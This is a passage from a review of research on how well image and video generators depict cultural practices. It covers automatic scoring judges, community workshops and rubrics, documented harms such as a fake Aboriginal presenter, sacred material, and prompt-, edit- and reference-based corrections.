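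Better pictures may be harder to score. Qwen-Image had the highest alignment of the three generators in the human study, yet GPT-4o's scores for Qwen-Image pictures had a correlation of only 0.27 with human ratings, compared with 0.53 for FLUX. CLIPScore's correlation for Qwen-Image was -0.28, meaning that its scores tended to be higher for pictures that people rated lower. People also agreed less with one another about Qwen-Image (0.40, against 0.65 for FLUX), perhaps because the remaining errors were less obvious. Pictures from newer generators could be hard to score for the same reason.

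Nayak and colleagues tested six automatic scores on their own pictures of greetings, family life and other customs. UnifiedReward, a small model trained to grade images, and VIEScore, a set of grading instructions for GPT-4o, best matched people's ratings of how well a picture fit its prompt, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.30. People's ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with one another. CLIPScore again did poorly.

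VIEScore also gives reasons for its scores, but they often differed from the reasons people gave. Four language models rated the overlap at 2.19 out of 5 on average, and the researchers checked 100 of these ratings by hand. Giving GPT-4o the guidelines written for human raters raised the overlap to 2.37 and the correlation to 0.32. Training a model to grade images seems to help more, even when the training isn't specific to culture. UnifiedReward's underlying model had a correlation of only 0.17 before this training.

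Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, trained a small judge on the cultural ratings themselves. It gives each picture a score $r$, and training adjusts the scores so that the picture people preferred is likely to win:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

In one pair of pictures, children play taiko drums at a Japanese festival. A rater rejected one picture because the sticks don't hit the drums. The judge gave the rejected picture 0.44 and the other 1.14, which corresponds to a 67% chance that the better picture wins.

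The trained judge picked the picture that human raters preferred in 83.5% of pairs, compared with 76.8% for VQAScore, 72.5% for GPT-4o and 52.6% for CLIPScore, where chance would give 50%. But Chang and Chen had removed the pairs with nearly equal human ratings, and only their own judge had been trained on this kind of data. The pairs also came from four generators of quite different quality, so a judge could get many of them right by learning to recognise each generator's style.

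VQAScore beat GPT-4o here despite doing so badly on CULTIVate, probably because Nayak and colleagues' prompts describe the scene, so a picture that matches the words is often right. When a CULTIVate prompt gives only the name of a practice, a score based on the prompt can't show whether the picture is right unless the scoring model has already learned the practice.

### When models supply the standard and the verdict

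If a language model lacks knowledge of a practice, it may write a poor list of what a picture should show, and a vision-language model with the same gap may fail to detect what is wrong in the picture. A picture that people from the culture reject would then score well. AHEaD partly avoids this by having the vision-language model only describe the picture, but the model still can't list a gesture it can't recognise. The instruction to "capture visual elements of a typical scene" could also lead it to list expected elements that aren't in the picture.

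*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* tested the two steps separately. In workshops, 27 people worked out criteria for two aids used by blind people in Britain and four objects from Kerala and Tamil Nadu in southern India. GPT-4o also wrote criteria for these objects. Its criteria for the sari overlapped a good deal with the community's, but its criteria for the *mridangam* left out the black disc on the drumhead, which the drum needs for its tone. For a braille notetaker, a device for reading and writing by touch, GPT-4o required a screen.

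GPT-4o then applied the communities' criteria to 50 generated pictures of each object, and a researcher who had worked with the community did the same. A picture passed only if it met every criterion. The last column is calculated from the first and shows how often a judge that rejected every picture would have agreed with the researcher. All figures are in per cent:

| Object | Passed by researcher | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement if all rejected |
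|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40 | 44 | 84 | 60 |
| Braille notetaker | 8 | 20 | 82 | 92 |
| *Pallanguzhi* (board game) | 18 | 12 | 78 | 82 |
| *Mridangam* (drum) | 10 | 21 | 84 | 90 |
| Kasavu sari | 12 | 21 | 88 | 88 |
| *Chundan vallam* (snake boat) | 0 | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Agreement was 78 to 88%, but for every object except the cane, rejecting everything would have done as well or better. GPT-4o was too lenient for five of the six objects. It passed 17% of the snake boats, although none met the criteria.

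GPT-4o's errors as a judge were mostly about shape and arrangement. It agreed with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 43% of the time on the shape of the boat's stern and 39% on whether the braille dots formed valid characters. It may also judge cultural practices poorly, because they depend on how bodies and objects are arranged. Good criteria are not enough if the judge can't apply them, though GPT-4o is now an old model and newer ones may do better.

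Malakouti and colleagues respond to the circularity problem by arguing that people can check the lists. A list is easier to inspect than a single mark from a judge. The annotators marked 90% of the entries as correct and rated the lists' coverage at 4.5 out of 5, and only 26 of 378 reported that something was missing.

This works well for wrong entries but less well for omissions, because people who read a plausible list may not think of what it leaves out. Omissions were common in GPT-4o's criteria for the six objects. Nationality is also only a rough guide to what a person knows. Someone from Jakarta could approve a list for the Nias stone jump without noticing that it omits the stepping stone.

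Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Lyu and colleagues had three models propose visual evidence for the values an image conveys, and then had models check each proposal and vote. If three models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong about 10% of the time:

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

If three models each misjudge 20% of the pictures, and they misjudge the same ones, their majority vote is also wrong 20% of the time. Such shared errors seem more likely for a rare practice, because the models probably learned from similar web pages.

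Automatic scorers can also use outside references. *CAIRe* (2025) links a picture to entries in a large multilingual knowledge base and gives those entries to a language model, which scores how strongly the picture relates to a given culture. It outperformed language models without this step on both of its test sets, one of which concentrates on rare subjects. *Exposing Blindspots* combines retrieved and curated knowledge with questions about the picture, and also uses reviewers from the six countries it covers. Retrieval can supply facts that a judge lacks, but only if someone has documented the practice. Like Shi and colleagues' CultureVQA, *CAIRe* judges which culture a picture belongs to, not whether it shows the right practice.

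### A score for intangible heritage

Intangible cultural heritage is UNESCO's term for living traditions such as crafts, rituals and performing arts. *Computable evaluation of visual cultural bias in intangible cultural heritage text-to-image models* (Ren and Wu, November 2026) proposes a way to score generated images of these traditions. The method checks for three kinds of error: symbols that don't match the tradition, a style that departs from it, and a distorted context.

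Ren and Wu's framework analyses the cultural meaning of an image, matches its visual features, measures how far it deviates from the tradition, and then combines the results into one deviation score. The scores differed clearly between generators and between kinds of heritage. Ren and Wu report that the scores were closely related to experts' judgments.

The framework focuses on patterns, shapes, colours and technical features. This suits embroidery or paper-cutting, where much of the tradition is visible in the finished object, but seems less suited to a ritual or a dance, where the action matters most. The framework could be less accurate for performances even if its scores agreed closely with experts' scores across a mixture of crafts and performances.

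### Which people a score should match

A model that scores cultural accuracy well for one community may score it poorly for another in the same region. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, asked 19 people from five African communities to score 199 illustrated stories about living with diabetes on a scale from 0 to 100. Five current models, including GPT-5.5, scored the same stories. The models' scores correlated with the community's at 0.82 to 0.89 for the Luo of Kenya and at 0.67 to 0.80 for the Hausa of Nigeria. For the AmaXhosa of South Africa, no correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For the Xichangana community in Mozambique, the models' scores were 35 to 45 points higher than the community's.

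These stories included text, so a judge could rely partly on names and wording, and the results may not apply to single pictures. But the differences between communities suggest that a good average correlation is not enough to trust a judge for every community. Correlations alone would not have revealed the leniency, either here or in Gemini's marks for video.

An automatic score that agrees strongly with one group of people may not agree with another. In *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), five American and five Chinese annotators rated 626 generated pictures of food, fashion and architecture. Annotators agreed well within each group, but the correlation between the groups' average marks was -0.12. Lee and colleagues deliberately included questions on which the groups were likely to differ, such as how good convenience-store food looks. These are partly matters of taste, so the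 groups would probably agree more about whether a picture shows a named dance correctly.

The six models tested as judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rarely gave a picture a 1 or 2 out of 5. On the 213 pictures that the American raters scored 2 or lower on average, the models gave a 1 or 2 only 10 to 24% of the time. Telling a model to answer as an American or a Chinese person helped only partly.

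For pictures of China, the models' scores were much closer to the Chinese annotators' scores than to the Americans'. A test of cultural accuracy needs this agreement with local people, but it may not reflect knowledge of China, because the Chinese annotators and the models both tended to give these pictures higher scores. If the models are simply lenient, they would also score an exaggerated picture highly, and so agree with outsiders who like it rather than local people who reject it.

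## What people from the depicted cultures report

Most human ratings so far came from people answering researchers' questions, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. A few teams have instead asked people from the depicted cultures what they would want from a picture, and let them argue about it. These studies are small, so they don't reliably show how often a generator fails, but they are much better at finding errors that no researcher had thought to list.

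### South Asian focus groups, 2023

The 2023 study by Qadri and colleagues is now mostly of historical interest, because it used early versions of DALL·E, Stable Diffusion, Imagen and Parti. Of its 36 participants, 17 were academics, 9 worked in museums, the arts or similar fields, and 10 knew the culture from living in it.

Each person attended two 90-minute sessions with people from the same country. In the first, they discussed good and bad depictions of their culture in the media, then suggested prompts, which the researchers turned into a set of 120. The researchers reworded prompts that might fail for reasons unrelated to culture. For example, "A day in Lahore" could produce pictures of daylight, so they used "People spending their day in Lahore". In the second session, participants noted what was right and wrong in the pictures, then discussed them.

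Some subjects were missing. Heer Ranjha is a love story about a couple from rural Punjab, but the generator drew a man dressed like a monarch and left out Heer. The models produced recognisable imitations of Monet and Picasso, but not of the Pakistani painters Sadequain and Gulgee.

In other pictures, a dominant culture replaced a smaller one. Pictures for Bangladesh's Language Day, which honours Bengali, contained Hindi lettering. The prompt "Indian cultural dancers" produced upper-caste forms such as Bharatanatyam, and the men's dance *bhangra*, but not the women's dance *giddha*. One participant, a Dalit academic (Dalits are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy), explained that a prompt for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali had produced an upper-caste Diwali. An outsider would almost certainly have accepted that picture because it did show Diwali.

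Participants also recognised an outsider's viewpoint in the images. A prompt about Peshawar produced a dusty street with a few rickshaws, but none of the old markets or carved woodwork that a Pakistani participant had hoped for. An Indian participant compared the pictures to "tourist's photos", and many of the training pictures may have been just that. Several participants felt that powerful groups within South Asia depict their neighbours as badly as Western outsiders do.

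Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants repeatedly remarked on how Indian everything looked, while the Indian groups raised this less forcefully. All participants spoke English, and the researchers suspect that most were urban and upper-class, so the study probably didn't include people who perform village rituals.

### Workshops and evaluations in 2025

Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) worked with 59 people from 19 countries for *Back to the Communities*. They had planned to turn a long list of cultural elements into a benchmark, but the 34 participants in their online workshops persuaded them not to. Cultural experts in particular warned against a universal test and wanted communities to do the judging.

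The workshops used Google's Gemini app. When participants wanted a picture of breakfast with *canjeero*, a Somali flatbread, they got something closer to Indian chapati or Ethiopian injera. A participant from Myanmar had tried almost every AI platform for pictures of Rohingya culture, and the faces and objects were always wrong, no matter how clearly he described them.

One participant proposed that a model should refuse such requests and explain that it has no information about the community, or no permission to depict it. Kiden and colleagues also suggest that a model prompt the user for more detail or generate several different pictures when it is uncertain. All of these responses require the system to detect when it lacks information. A diffusion model has no obvious way to do this, since its pictures of unfamiliar practices are as sharp as its pictures of familiar ones.

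The team then tested Gemini on eight countries, with 13 prompts per country and three pictures per prompt, for a total of 312 pictures. For each country, a member of the research team and two or three other people from that culture wrote down what they expected to see, then rated and discussed the pictures. Writing down their expectations first was a sensible precaution, because a plausible picture can make people forget what is missing.

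Raters found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and considered about half of those demeaning. Pictures of birthdays did worst. For Ireland and Mexico, the generator replaced the birthday with the country's most famous festival. The Irish picture showed a St Patrick's Day party, with leprechaun hats and shamrocks. Mexican raters recognised decorations from the Day of the Dead and blamed the Pixar film *Coco*.

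The percentages are based on a handful of acquaintances per country. The prompts covered everyday subjects such as families and breakfasts, not rituals. Gemini may also have reused parts of earlier pictures, which would make its output look less varied than it was.

### Documented harm and predicted harm

Nobody doubts that false pictures exist, but it is harder to show what they do to people.

The clearest case of deception comes from Australia. *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'* (Guenzler, 2026) describes "Jarren", an apparently Aboriginal wildlife presenter in random body paint, generated by a South African man living in New Zealand. The accounts had close to 200,000 followers, many of whom seemed to think Jarren was real, and offered subscriptions at $2.99 a month. The pages described the videos as "digitally created for education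 & awareness", but filters deleted comments that called them AI-generated. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the case as *AI-Generated Indigenous Avatar Sparks Outcry Over Cultural Appropriation* (2026).

An invented person misled people in videos that were supposed to be educational, but nobody measured what viewers came to believe about Aboriginal culture. In *How AI images are ‘flattening’ Indigenous cultures*, McMullan and Stasiuk (2025) expect generated pictures to spread into teaching and travel brochures, but they cite no case where this has misled anyone. They do report that Adobe's stock-photo service offered for sale generated pictures of "Indigenous Australians" with meaningless body markings, although real markings have great significance in many First Nations cultures.

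The effect on tourism is also a prediction, and people disagree about whether the pictures would attract visitors or deter them. Generators drew grass-thatched huts even when the prompt named Uganda's capital, Kampala, and Ugandan raters feared that such pictures would put visitors off. Swiss raters found stereotypes in every picture of Switzerland but considered none of them demeaning, because the country uses much the same idealised image to attract tourists.

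Accounts from people in small communities document both the failure of generators to depict their cultures at all and the frustration this causes. The Rohingya participant had to do far more work than someone asking for an American breakfast, and still got nothing usable. These accounts don't establish whether such gaps erode a culture. A Bangladeshi participant in the 2023 study worried that young people growing up abroad would lose touch with what distinguishes their culture from neighbouring ones. This is plausible, but it would take years to observe.

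Raters in five of the eight countries complained that clothes were too patterned, too elaborate or out of date. Pakistani raters felt that the pictures made the *shalwar kameez*, an everyday outfit of tunic and trousers, look like theatre costume. The evidence of social harm comes mainly from people's accounts of their lives. Irish raters living abroad were more bothered than those at home by how often the pictures showed pints of Guinness, because it reminded them of slights they had experienced.

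Another fear is lost income. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) warns that communities can lose money and recognition when AI reproduces their traditional patterns without credit or payment. The fake presenter's subscription offer shows that someone tried to profit, but not that an Aboriginal guide lost work.

The least documented harm is that false pictures could enter archives and the training sets of later models. None of these authors traced a picture that far. The mechanism is simple, however, and rare practices are the most exposed to it. Suppose the web holds 100 genuine photographs labelled with the name of a practice, and users post 50 generated pictures under the same name. The false share is

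$$\frac{50}{100 + 50} \approx 33\%$$

For a practice with a million genuine photographs, the same 50 pictures would make up 0.005%. A generator trained on the first collection would learn what the name refers to partly from errors in earlier generators' images.

Developers can try to filter out generated pictures, but unlabelled ones like Jarren's are hard to detect. The usual quality filters might even favour them, because CLIP is biased towards stereotypical elements and could keep the generated costume while discarding an unremarkable photograph of the real event. Archives have a similar problem with repetition. *Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP) and Indigenous Data Sovereignty Guide* (Janke, Wright and Langford, 2026) describes how half-truths about Indigenous Australians multiply online until "one error becomes a hundred". This description covers internet information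 generally, much of which is far older than image generators.

### Who decides what is accurate

People from a culture can often tell a false picture of it from a true one, but they don't always agree. In the workshops reported in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, participants disagreed about the appropriateness of 33% of the pictures, even though each showed a single object, such as a drum or a cane.

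Kiden and colleagues measured agreement in their eight groups with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance. These are the averages over all their questions, including how people felt about a picture:

| Country | Average alpha |
|---|---|
| Pakistan | 0.53 |
| Ireland | 0.42 |
| Kazakhstan | 0.36 |
| Switzerland | 0.29 |
| Uganda | 0.28 |
| Mexico | 0.19 |
| South Korea | 0.01 |
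| Nigeria | -0.06 |

Even the highest agreement score is below the usual threshold of 0.67. High agreement isn't necessarily reassuring either, since the Pakistani and Irish groups consisted of women of similar age. In the Nigerian group, the two men rather liked some pictures that the only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found demeaning.

Sometimes the rater who disagrees with the others is right. One picture of a person in Switzerland showed Bavarian lederhosen. Two French-speaking Swiss raters gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, and the only German-speaking rater gave it 1. The picture still averaged 3.3, even though the clothes were from the wrong country.

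Practices also vary and change. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 37 people from India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka wrote prompts about their own cultures, assessed the pictures alone and then discussed them in four-hour workshops. In the Pakistani workshop, one person described the new year festival of Nauroz as ten days of celebrations with egg-breaking contests. Another knew it for music and sports, and a third had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi. An Indian participant said Punjabi women used to cover their heads, as her mother did, but she no longer sees this even in villages.

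The "thick" in the title comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink reports that someone closed one eye, while a thick one explains what the wink meant and to whom. The participants' objections to the pictures fell into five groups:

| Dimension | Typical objection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | A particular thing has the wrong form | Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower |
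| Missingness | Something expected never appears | No beaches in pictures of Sri Lanka |
| Specificity | The details belong to another group | Arab-style dress in Pakistan |
| Coherence | Things don't go together, or nobody behaves like that | People boating at a Sikh temple |
| Connotation | Possible details give a bad impression | Beards on all the men in Pakistan |

Fixed benchmarks work best for the items at the top of this table. There is only one Lotus Tower, so a program, or an outsider with a photograph, can check whether a picture of it is accurate. A benchmark can also repeat the same questions for every new model, at a cost low enough to cover thousands of pictures and many countries. Without these repeated tests, nobody could tell whether generators are improving, and a company could dismiss each complaint as an anecdote.

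Other judgments depend more on knowing how people live. Participants often couldn't state that knowledge as a rule and said only that a picture had a certain "vibe". Discussion can help people express some of it, and can also change their minds. The Pakistani group debated whether they wanted images to show clean, modern cities or the stray cats and electricity poles they live with. A reference photograph can't settle that debate, because both kinds of city exist.

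A four-hour workshop covers few pictures, and its conclusions may not apply in the next province. Qadri and colleagues accept these limits and want to use both workshops and thin tests, keeping the tests for thin questions. The community-written rubrics are a compromise, because a program can apply them. When people applied the rubrics by hand, the results matched the majority's verdict on over 80% of the workshop pictures, though the rubrics came from those same workshop discussions. The rubrics leave out criteria that participants disputed, which keeps them stable but may favour the dominant view.

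Rubrics can also record a preference between two correct depictions. For example, braille notetakers come with either an ordinary keyboard or a braille keyboard, and blind participants wanted pictures to show the braille keyboard.

The case for workshops is strongest when nobody has yet written down what matters about a practice. Once people have, much of it can be checked with a fixed test. Nias villagers may disagree about how a jumper should dress, but a jumper who touches the stone has failed, and that can be checked every time.

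### Practices that custodians do not want shown

For some practices, a more accurate picture would do more harm. Janke and colleagues explain that some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander material is "Secret/Sacred" and that people should not share it at all. Material that is publicly available isn't necessarily acceptable to share. They give the example of a Wikipedia page that still cites a 1930s anthropologist whose writings contain both such material and misinformation. An image generator that learned from such sources could reveal restricted material, distort it, or both.

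Some cultural knowledge is restricted to certain people, but a generator gives the same picture to anyone who types the prompt. Vaughan and Woolagoodja (2026), in *How AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge*, point out that gender, age or ceremonial authority can determine who may know something, and that general-purpose AI doesn't account for this.

Australian institutions already apply such rules to people. AIATSIS, the national institute for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander studies, holds that the knowledge in its collections belongs to the custodians of that knowledge, and communities can set conditions on copies of images. The Australian Society of Authors tells writers who use AI to ask whether their work avoids showing sacred, secret or sensitive material. The law offers less protection, because copyright doesn't always cover traditional stories and images,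 and sometimes it has expired. In July 2026 Australia was still considering a separate law. ArtsHub's *First Nations intellectual property vs AI* reports that Arts Law, a legal service for artists, objected that a data-mining proposal "gravely undermines" First Nations cultural and intellectual property. Consent is therefore already an issue when developers build a dataset.

Refusing to depict a restricted practice is the obvious response, but current tests cannot reward it because they score correct details. Nayak and colleagues left refused prompts out of their comparison. To reward refusal, a test would need some prompts for which the right result is no picture. Writing those prompts is awkward because a public list of secret ceremonies would reveal part of what it is meant to protect. Only the ceremonies' custodians could decide what such a list may contain.

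A broad refusal would also harm people who want to be depicted. The Rohingya participant asked for better pictures, and a model that declined every request about a small community would give him none. A refusal message should at least distinguish between "we don't know" and "we may not", as the workshop participant's proposal did.

These objections do not amount to a rejection of AI. Vaughan, a researcher, and Woolagoodja, a Dambimangari Traditional Owner, used Claude to read old field notebooks about the Wororra people of north-western Australia, and later restricted it to sources they trusted. They are now developing a closed system that the community would govern, partly for young people who live in town, away from their Country. The system is meant for conversation about cultural knowledge, not for making pictures, but the same arrangement could let a community decide which images a generator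 learns from and who may request images from it.

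## Corrections made at the time of generation

A user who can't retrain a generator can still change what it receives. The simplest change is to describe the practice instead of relying on its name. For the Nias stone jump, such a prompt might be:

> A barefoot young man, seen from the side, leaps over a flat-topped stone pillar taller than he is. His body is bent and turned sideways, his hands are drawn in, and there is clear space between him and the stone below. A much smaller stepping stone stands in front. He wears a black waistcoat with yellow and red trim. Villagers in everyday clothes watch beside steep-roofed wooden houses in South Nias.

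This prompt is an untested illustration. The jump comes first because some older encoders process only 77 tokens, and a cut near the end would remove the houses but not the action. The prompt also leaves out "no mat" because generators often handle negation badly, and the word "mat" could put one in the picture.

The description should help prevent errors that come from misreading the name, such as showing someone hopping between rocks in a stream. It also includes details that the name may not convey, such as the stepping stone, and specifying everyday clothes should make exaggerated costume less likely. But it can't guarantee that the image will show the gap between foot and stone, and a generator that has learned leaping mostly from athletics may still draw a high jumper. The user also has to know the practice well enough to describe it, and a commercial prompt rewriter may add stereotypes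 afterwards.

### Looking up the facts automatically

*Culture-TRIP* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the description. The program looks up the item named in the prompt on Wikipedia and searches the wider web if it finds too little. The language model adds the useful facts to the prompt, then scores the result from 0 to 10 on each of five criteria: clarity, background, purpose, visual details and comparison with well-known objects. If the total is 40 or less, the model writes feedback and revises the prompt, for up to five rounds.

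Sixty-six people who knew one of eight countries well ranked pictures made by Stable Diffusion 2 from four versions of each prompt. A lower average rank is better, and 2.5 would mean no preference:

| Prompt | Cultural representation | Match with the description |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.73 | 2.53 |
| With unedited facts added | 2.53 | 2.66 |
| Refined for clarity, background and purpose | 2.56 | 2.51 |
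| Refined on all five criteria | 2.18 | 2.30 |

The full method beat the original prompt 61% of the time, against 50% by chance. The gain was larger for names that are rare in Re-LAION's captions, which is encouraging for unfamiliar practices. Simply pasting the facts into the prompt made the pictures match the description less well, probably because much of an encyclopedia article isn't about appearance.

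However, only 5 of the 25 items per country were dances, music, festivals or religious occasions. The criterion that rewards comparisons could also cause errors when the item is an action. Comparing the stone jump to the high jump may help a reader, but it could lead a generator to draw a bar and a mat.

*SAVIER* (Thai, Khong and Le, 2026) tested Culture-TRIP on two newer generators, using 50 prompts that each named one Vietnamese item or custom. A vision-language judge checked the images against human-verified lists of required features. Culture-TRIP raised the score from 44.8% to 59.1% in FLUX.1-dev, but only from 52.9% to 55.6% in SDXL. In FLUX.1-dev, the images' rated relevance to China also rose, from 2.54 to 3.08 out of 5, while their relevance to Vietnam stayed at 2.50. The longer prompts apparently added correct details but also worsened cultural blending.

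### Dividing the prompt among several agents

In *When Cultures Meet*, Bhalerao, Ignat and colleagues (2025) used five agents (language models with assigned roles) to write prompts for pictures of a person from one country at a landmark in another. A moderator gave out the tasks. One agent then described the person's country and clothes, another described their age and gender, and a third described the landmark. These three questioned each other for two rounds, and the fifth agent condensed the result to 77 tokens. For a Vietnamese girl at the Golden Gate Bridge, the agents replaced "traditional attire" with *áo dài*, a long tunic, and added the bridge's orange-red towers.

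Compared with a simple one-sentence prompt, the agents' prompts raised image quality on a scale from 0 to 1 from 0.48 to 0.77 in AltDiffusion and from 0.45 to 0.65 in a smaller version of FLUX. However, this score measures realism and variety, not cultural accuracy, and the improvement in CLIPScore was not statistically significant. The error counts are more informative. With simple prompts, FLUX left out the landmark in 15 of 75 pictures, while the agents' prompts led to landmark errors in 2 of 75. Errors in drawing people fell from 10 to 5.

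These tests mostly cover clothes and buildings, since the people only stand in front of a landmark. The simple prompts also asked for traditional dress, so the comparison can't show whether the agents add costume where it doesn't belong. Bhalerao and colleagues did not compare the agents' prompts with equally detailed prompts written by a single agent, so the gain may come from the extra detail alone.

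*When Cultures Move* (Li et al., May 2026), a related study of video generation, tests a method in which three agents separately describe the person, the action and the location, and a fourth merges their descriptions. It compares this method with the original prompt, a single agent that rewrites the whole prompt, and three agents working in sequence. The 243 prompts cover eating, music and dance in China, the United States and Romania, and two-thirds of them mix the three cultures.

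Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the parallel agents' clips an average of 3.61 out of 5 for cultural relevance. This was 38% higher than with the original prompts, but only 5.6% higher than with a single agent. The original prompts must therefore have averaged about 2.61 and the single agent about 3.42, so one agent already provided about four-fifths of the gain:

$$\frac{3.42 - 2.61}{3.61 - 2.61} \approx 0.8$$

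A second score, based on CLIP, rose by only 4.6%. The location improved most, from 2.86 to 4.43 in Gemini's marks. The CLIP-based score for the action hardly changed. Gemini's marks for the action rose, but they were based on only one frame from the middle of each clip.

CogVideoX-5B, the study's only video model, often showed people from behind, which hid their faces and clothes. Nobody from the three cultures rated the clips. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of cultural expertise from that of a longer prompt. Their results are decent evidence that a more detailed prompt improves a video's setting, but weak evidence that it corrects the action.

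### Editing the finished picture

An image editor takes a picture and an instruction, such as "remove the elephants", and produces a new version that keeps most of the original. Editing suits errors that involve a single object. It works much less well for making a picture more authentic in general, according to *Exposing Blindspots*, a study of six countries in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

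The researchers gave five editing models the same broad instruction five times in a row, to change the image to represent a subject in a given country. Seventeen people, two or three from each country, rated the original picture and the versions after one, three and five edits. Their score averages image quality and cultural representation. The table gives its change after five edits, in per cent:

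| Country | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1 Kontext | HiDream-E1.1 | Qwen-Image-Edit | NextStep-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | -2.4 | -58.4 | -63.4 | -64.0 | -64.2 |
| India | +0.9 | -28.1 | -23.6 | -19.1 | -31.2 |
| Kenya | -1.2 | -6.4 | -13.1 | -19.9 | -46.2 |
| South Korea | +2.3 | -64.6 | -64.3 | -61.1 | -48.1 |
| Nigeria | -10.4 | -62.6 | -69.5 | -66.1 | -68.6 |
| United States | -7.9 | -68.7 | -65.0 | -62.2 | -67.1 |

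For American pictures edited with FLUX, the score fell from about 4.3 out of 5 to 1.35. Meanwhile, CLIPScore rose by an average of 0.7% across all models and countries, so a program that relied on it would have kept editing.

The American pictures deteriorated about as much as the Nigerian ones, which suggests that repeated editing damages pictures of any culture, not only poorly represented ones. The combined score can't show how much of the loss was cultural. With so few raters, the smaller drops for India and Kenya may reflect how those raters used the scale. Stable Diffusion 3.5's scores changed much less, though its unedited pictures had scored lower than FLUX's in every country.

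For most of the other models, the steepest decline came between the first and third edits, so one precise edit is probably safer than a series of vague ones. However, the study did not test corrections of specific errors.

In another experiment, the researchers started with a plain green mannequin and added a background, local writing, food, clothes and accessories one at a time. The writing was often gibberish, and image quality was lowest at the last step. In a third experiment, two editors had to restyle whole scenes for a different country. They kept the layout and the pose but often made only superficial changes, such as a new colour scheme. This is a serious limitation for cultural practices, because an editor that restyled an athlete's high jump for Nias could change the clothes but leave the wrong jump intact.

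### Adding a reference photograph

A photograph can supply visual details that a text prompt fails to produce. IP-Adapter, a common add-on, converts the photograph into numbers that guide the image network alongside the encoded prompt, without retraining the generator.

Thai and colleagues tested this together with prompt revision. Their system, SAVIER, starts with a picture made from a Culture-TRIP prompt. The first step lists what the user asked for and up to five features of the named item, with quotations from Wikipedia. The second describes the picture without access to the prompt, so the request can't influence the description. The third compares the list with the description and writes at most three instructions, without negations. The generator then makes a new picture from the revised prompt and one or two reference photographs.

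The researchers also ran a version with the photographs but without the text repair. The table gives the percentage of required features in the pictures, weighted by importance:

| Input | SDXL | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 52.9 | 44.8 |
| Culture-TRIP prompt | 55.6 | 59.1 |
| Culture-TRIP prompt and photographs | 72.3 | 65.3 |
| Full SAVIER | 69.6 | 67.3 |

The photographs added 16.7 points in SDXL and 6.2 in FLUX.1-dev. The text repair changed the results by -2.7 and +2.1 points, respectively, which could be due to chance. This is the best evidence so far that some of what generators lack is visual and that better wording can't easily replace it.

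Photographs can also make pictures worse. Compared with Culture-TRIP alone, the full system made 8 of the 50 pictures worse in SDXL and 10 in FLUX.1-dev. A water puppet scene in SDXL improved from 50% to 100% of the required features, but a picture of Vietnamese drip coffee in FLUX.1-dev fell from 75% to 25% because it lost the metal filter.

The results are even less certain for actions. Only a minority of the prompts concern performances, customs or festivals, and the prompts for activities include instruments or clothes that identify the activity. A picture could therefore meet most of the requirements even if the performers' posture was wrong. Each method produced only one picture per prompt, and no people rated the pictures.

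Some systems now automate the work of finding good references. *ToolArtist* (2026) describes an agent that searches the web for facts and reference images, draws a picture, reviews it and tries again with a different prompt or different references. For a rare practice, such a search depends on the same sparse, badly labelled photographs as training does.

### Adding a skeleton or a real movement

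A skeleton gives the generator the posture directly, as a drawing of the joints and the lines between them. Methods such as ControlNet feed this drawing into an existing diffusion model. If $s$ is the skeleton, the network's prediction changes from $v(x_t, t, c)$ to

$$v(x_t, t, c, s)$$

When the generator is given a pose skeleton along with the prompt, its prediction in the early, noisy steps is an average over pictures that fit both the words and the posture. Even if the encoded prompt conveys little more than "young man leaping", the skeleton rules out an athlete arching backwards over a bar.

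A video needs a skeleton for every frame. According to *FlowDance* (2026), these methods generally take the sequence of poses from an existing video, pose-estimation software or another generator. *DANCER* (2025) reports that inaccurate skeletons can significantly degrade a generated dance, and therefore adds maps of depth, surface direction and body parts. A skeleton shows only the body, so for the stone jump the generator still has to draw the stone in the right place and at the right height.

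Yuan and colleagues come closest to using this method for less familiar dances, including Yangge, a Chinese folk dance. Their system turns a detailed description into three-dimensional movement, then gives the video model Wan-Animate a skeleton performing that movement and a picture of a dancer. But the system first needed 41 hours of dance data, 5 of them recorded with motion-capture equipment. Most village practices probably have no such collection.

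The generators in *Generating Key Postures of Bharatanatyam Adavus with Pose Estimation* learned from skeletons during training but received only a posture's label when they made a picture, so a user couldn't correct the posture by supplying a better skeleton.

Motion transfer takes the movement from a real video and applies it to different people or surroundings. *FastVMT* (2026) describes this as separating appearance from motion. *MotionRAG* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of video. The system searches a collection for clips whose captions resemble the prompt, extracts their movement, adapts it to a starting picture and passes it to a video generator. When the generator was CogVideoX, the action-similarity score rose from 59.9 to 65.8.

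Zhu and colleagues report that their system can also handle a new subject without further training if someone supplies a collection of relevant clips. In principle, a few good videos of the stone jump could be enough. But the search uses captions, so it would miss a clip labelled only "Nias, day 4". The tests used general and instructional videos, not videos of cultural practices.

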